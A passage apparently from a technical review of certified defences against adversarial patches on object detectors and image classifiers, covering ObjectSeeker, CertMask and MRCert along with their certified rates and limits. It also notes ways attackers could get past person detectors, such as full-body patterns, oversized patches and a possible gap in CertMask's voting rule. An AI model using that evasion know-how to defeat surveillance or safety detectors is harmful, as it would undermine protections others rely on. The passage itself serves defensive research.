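The low figures in the last column are partly unavoidable. Xiang and Mittal report that more than 15% of VOC objects and 44% of COCO objects are smaller than a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so the patch can cover the whole object and nobody could find it. But the last column is the relevant one for someone wearing a patch. Its figures are even lower on road photographs, where DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certified 30.6% of objects against distant patches and 2.1% against patches on the object.

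### Two patches

If an attacker puts one patch on the chest and another on the knees, blacking out everything above the hips leaves the knee patch in view, so ObjectSeeker has to apply its masks in pairs. With 120 masks, there are up to 7,260 combinations of two and 295,240 of three.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested a smaller set of 40 masks against pairs of patches on 200 VOC photographs, with each patch covering 0.5% of the image. They certified 51.7% of objects against patches far from the object, 24.6% against patches nearby and 5.1% against patches on the object. These figures are estimates rather than proofs, because there were so many possible pairs of positions that the team checked only one in 2,500.

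Defending against one patch is much more practical. The program can process the covered copies in parallel, and with eight graphics cards and some other optimizations, ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per VOC image. That is fast enough for live video on that hardware.

### Newer masks, for classifiers

The latest masking methods are for image classification, so they have no boxes to protect. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, tried to reduce the number of runs. An earlier method, PatchCleanser, applies masks in two rounds, so the number of runs can grow with the square of the number of masks. CertMask uses one round. For a square image of width L, masks of width M and a patch of width p, the number of masks needed to hide the patch at least once, wherever it is, is

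⌈L / (M − p)⌉²

The brackets mean rounding up. For an image 224 pixels wide, with masks of 96 pixels and a patch of 32, the formula gives 4², or 16 masks. It depends on the patch's size, so a defender can't choose CertMask's masks without that figure.

Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, but their rule for choosing the label may have a gap. Suppose each patch position is hidden in exactly one of the 16 copies. If the copies get different labels, the rule selects a label that appears exactly once, on the assumption that it came from the copy in which the patch is hidden. An attacker could then succeed by getting just one of the other 15 copies labelled "toaster", because "toaster" would appear once and the right label 15 times. The full procedure may include a condition that prevents this.

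Researchers also usually calculate certificates on clean test images with known answers, but in use, nobody knows whether a new image already contains a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual masking certificates can't solve this problem, because they require the label to stay the same under every pair of masks. If a patch has changed the label, some mask will hide the patch and restore the right label, so the labels will disagree and the image won't be certified.

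MRCert applies up to four masks at once to work out whether an image contains no patch, one patch or several. It can then certify some images that already have a patch, with a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide. A detector would need a similar method to identify which people in a camera's view its guarantee covers.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

The main objection, given in the full title of *Position* (2025), is that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Real attackers don't have to stay within the limits in the proof. The patch on the man's coat in the earlier park example covered 3.7% of the image, well over the 1% in the table. ObjectSeeker's rates for patches on the object fall as the patch grows.

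Defences are even harder to certify against whole outfits. If a pattern runs from neck to ankles, any copy of the image that hides the whole pattern shows at most the head or the feet. A certificate would require the detector to recognise a person from the head or feet alone, in every image. None of these studies reports certified rates for patterned clothing.

Certified defences can also do worse than filters in ordinary tests. Against one patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of about 69 for both certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, and about 87 for the best filters.

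But the 87 was measured against one attack, and a better attack could lower it. NAPGuard was one of those filters, and it did much worse when attackers took it into account. No pattern within the limits can lower a certified rate. ObjectSeeker's proof allows any colours inside the patch, including ones that no printer can produce, so it also covers any changes that printing and lighting make to the patch itself.

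In video, a guarantee for some frames may be enough. A tracker that can keep a person's track for three seconds (60 frames) without a detection needs only one detection in that time to keep following them. If detection is certified in even one of those frames, no patch within the certificate's limits can make the tracker lose the person. But all 60 frames may lack a certificate, for example while the person is far away and small in the image.

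The guarantee is most useful against patches that don't touch their target, such as those used by both Lee and Kolter and Saha's team to hide objects elsewhere in the picture. When the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, ObjectSeeker's certified rates for patches off the object barely changed. An attacker who wanted to hide one of those certified objects with a single patch would have to put it on the object itself.
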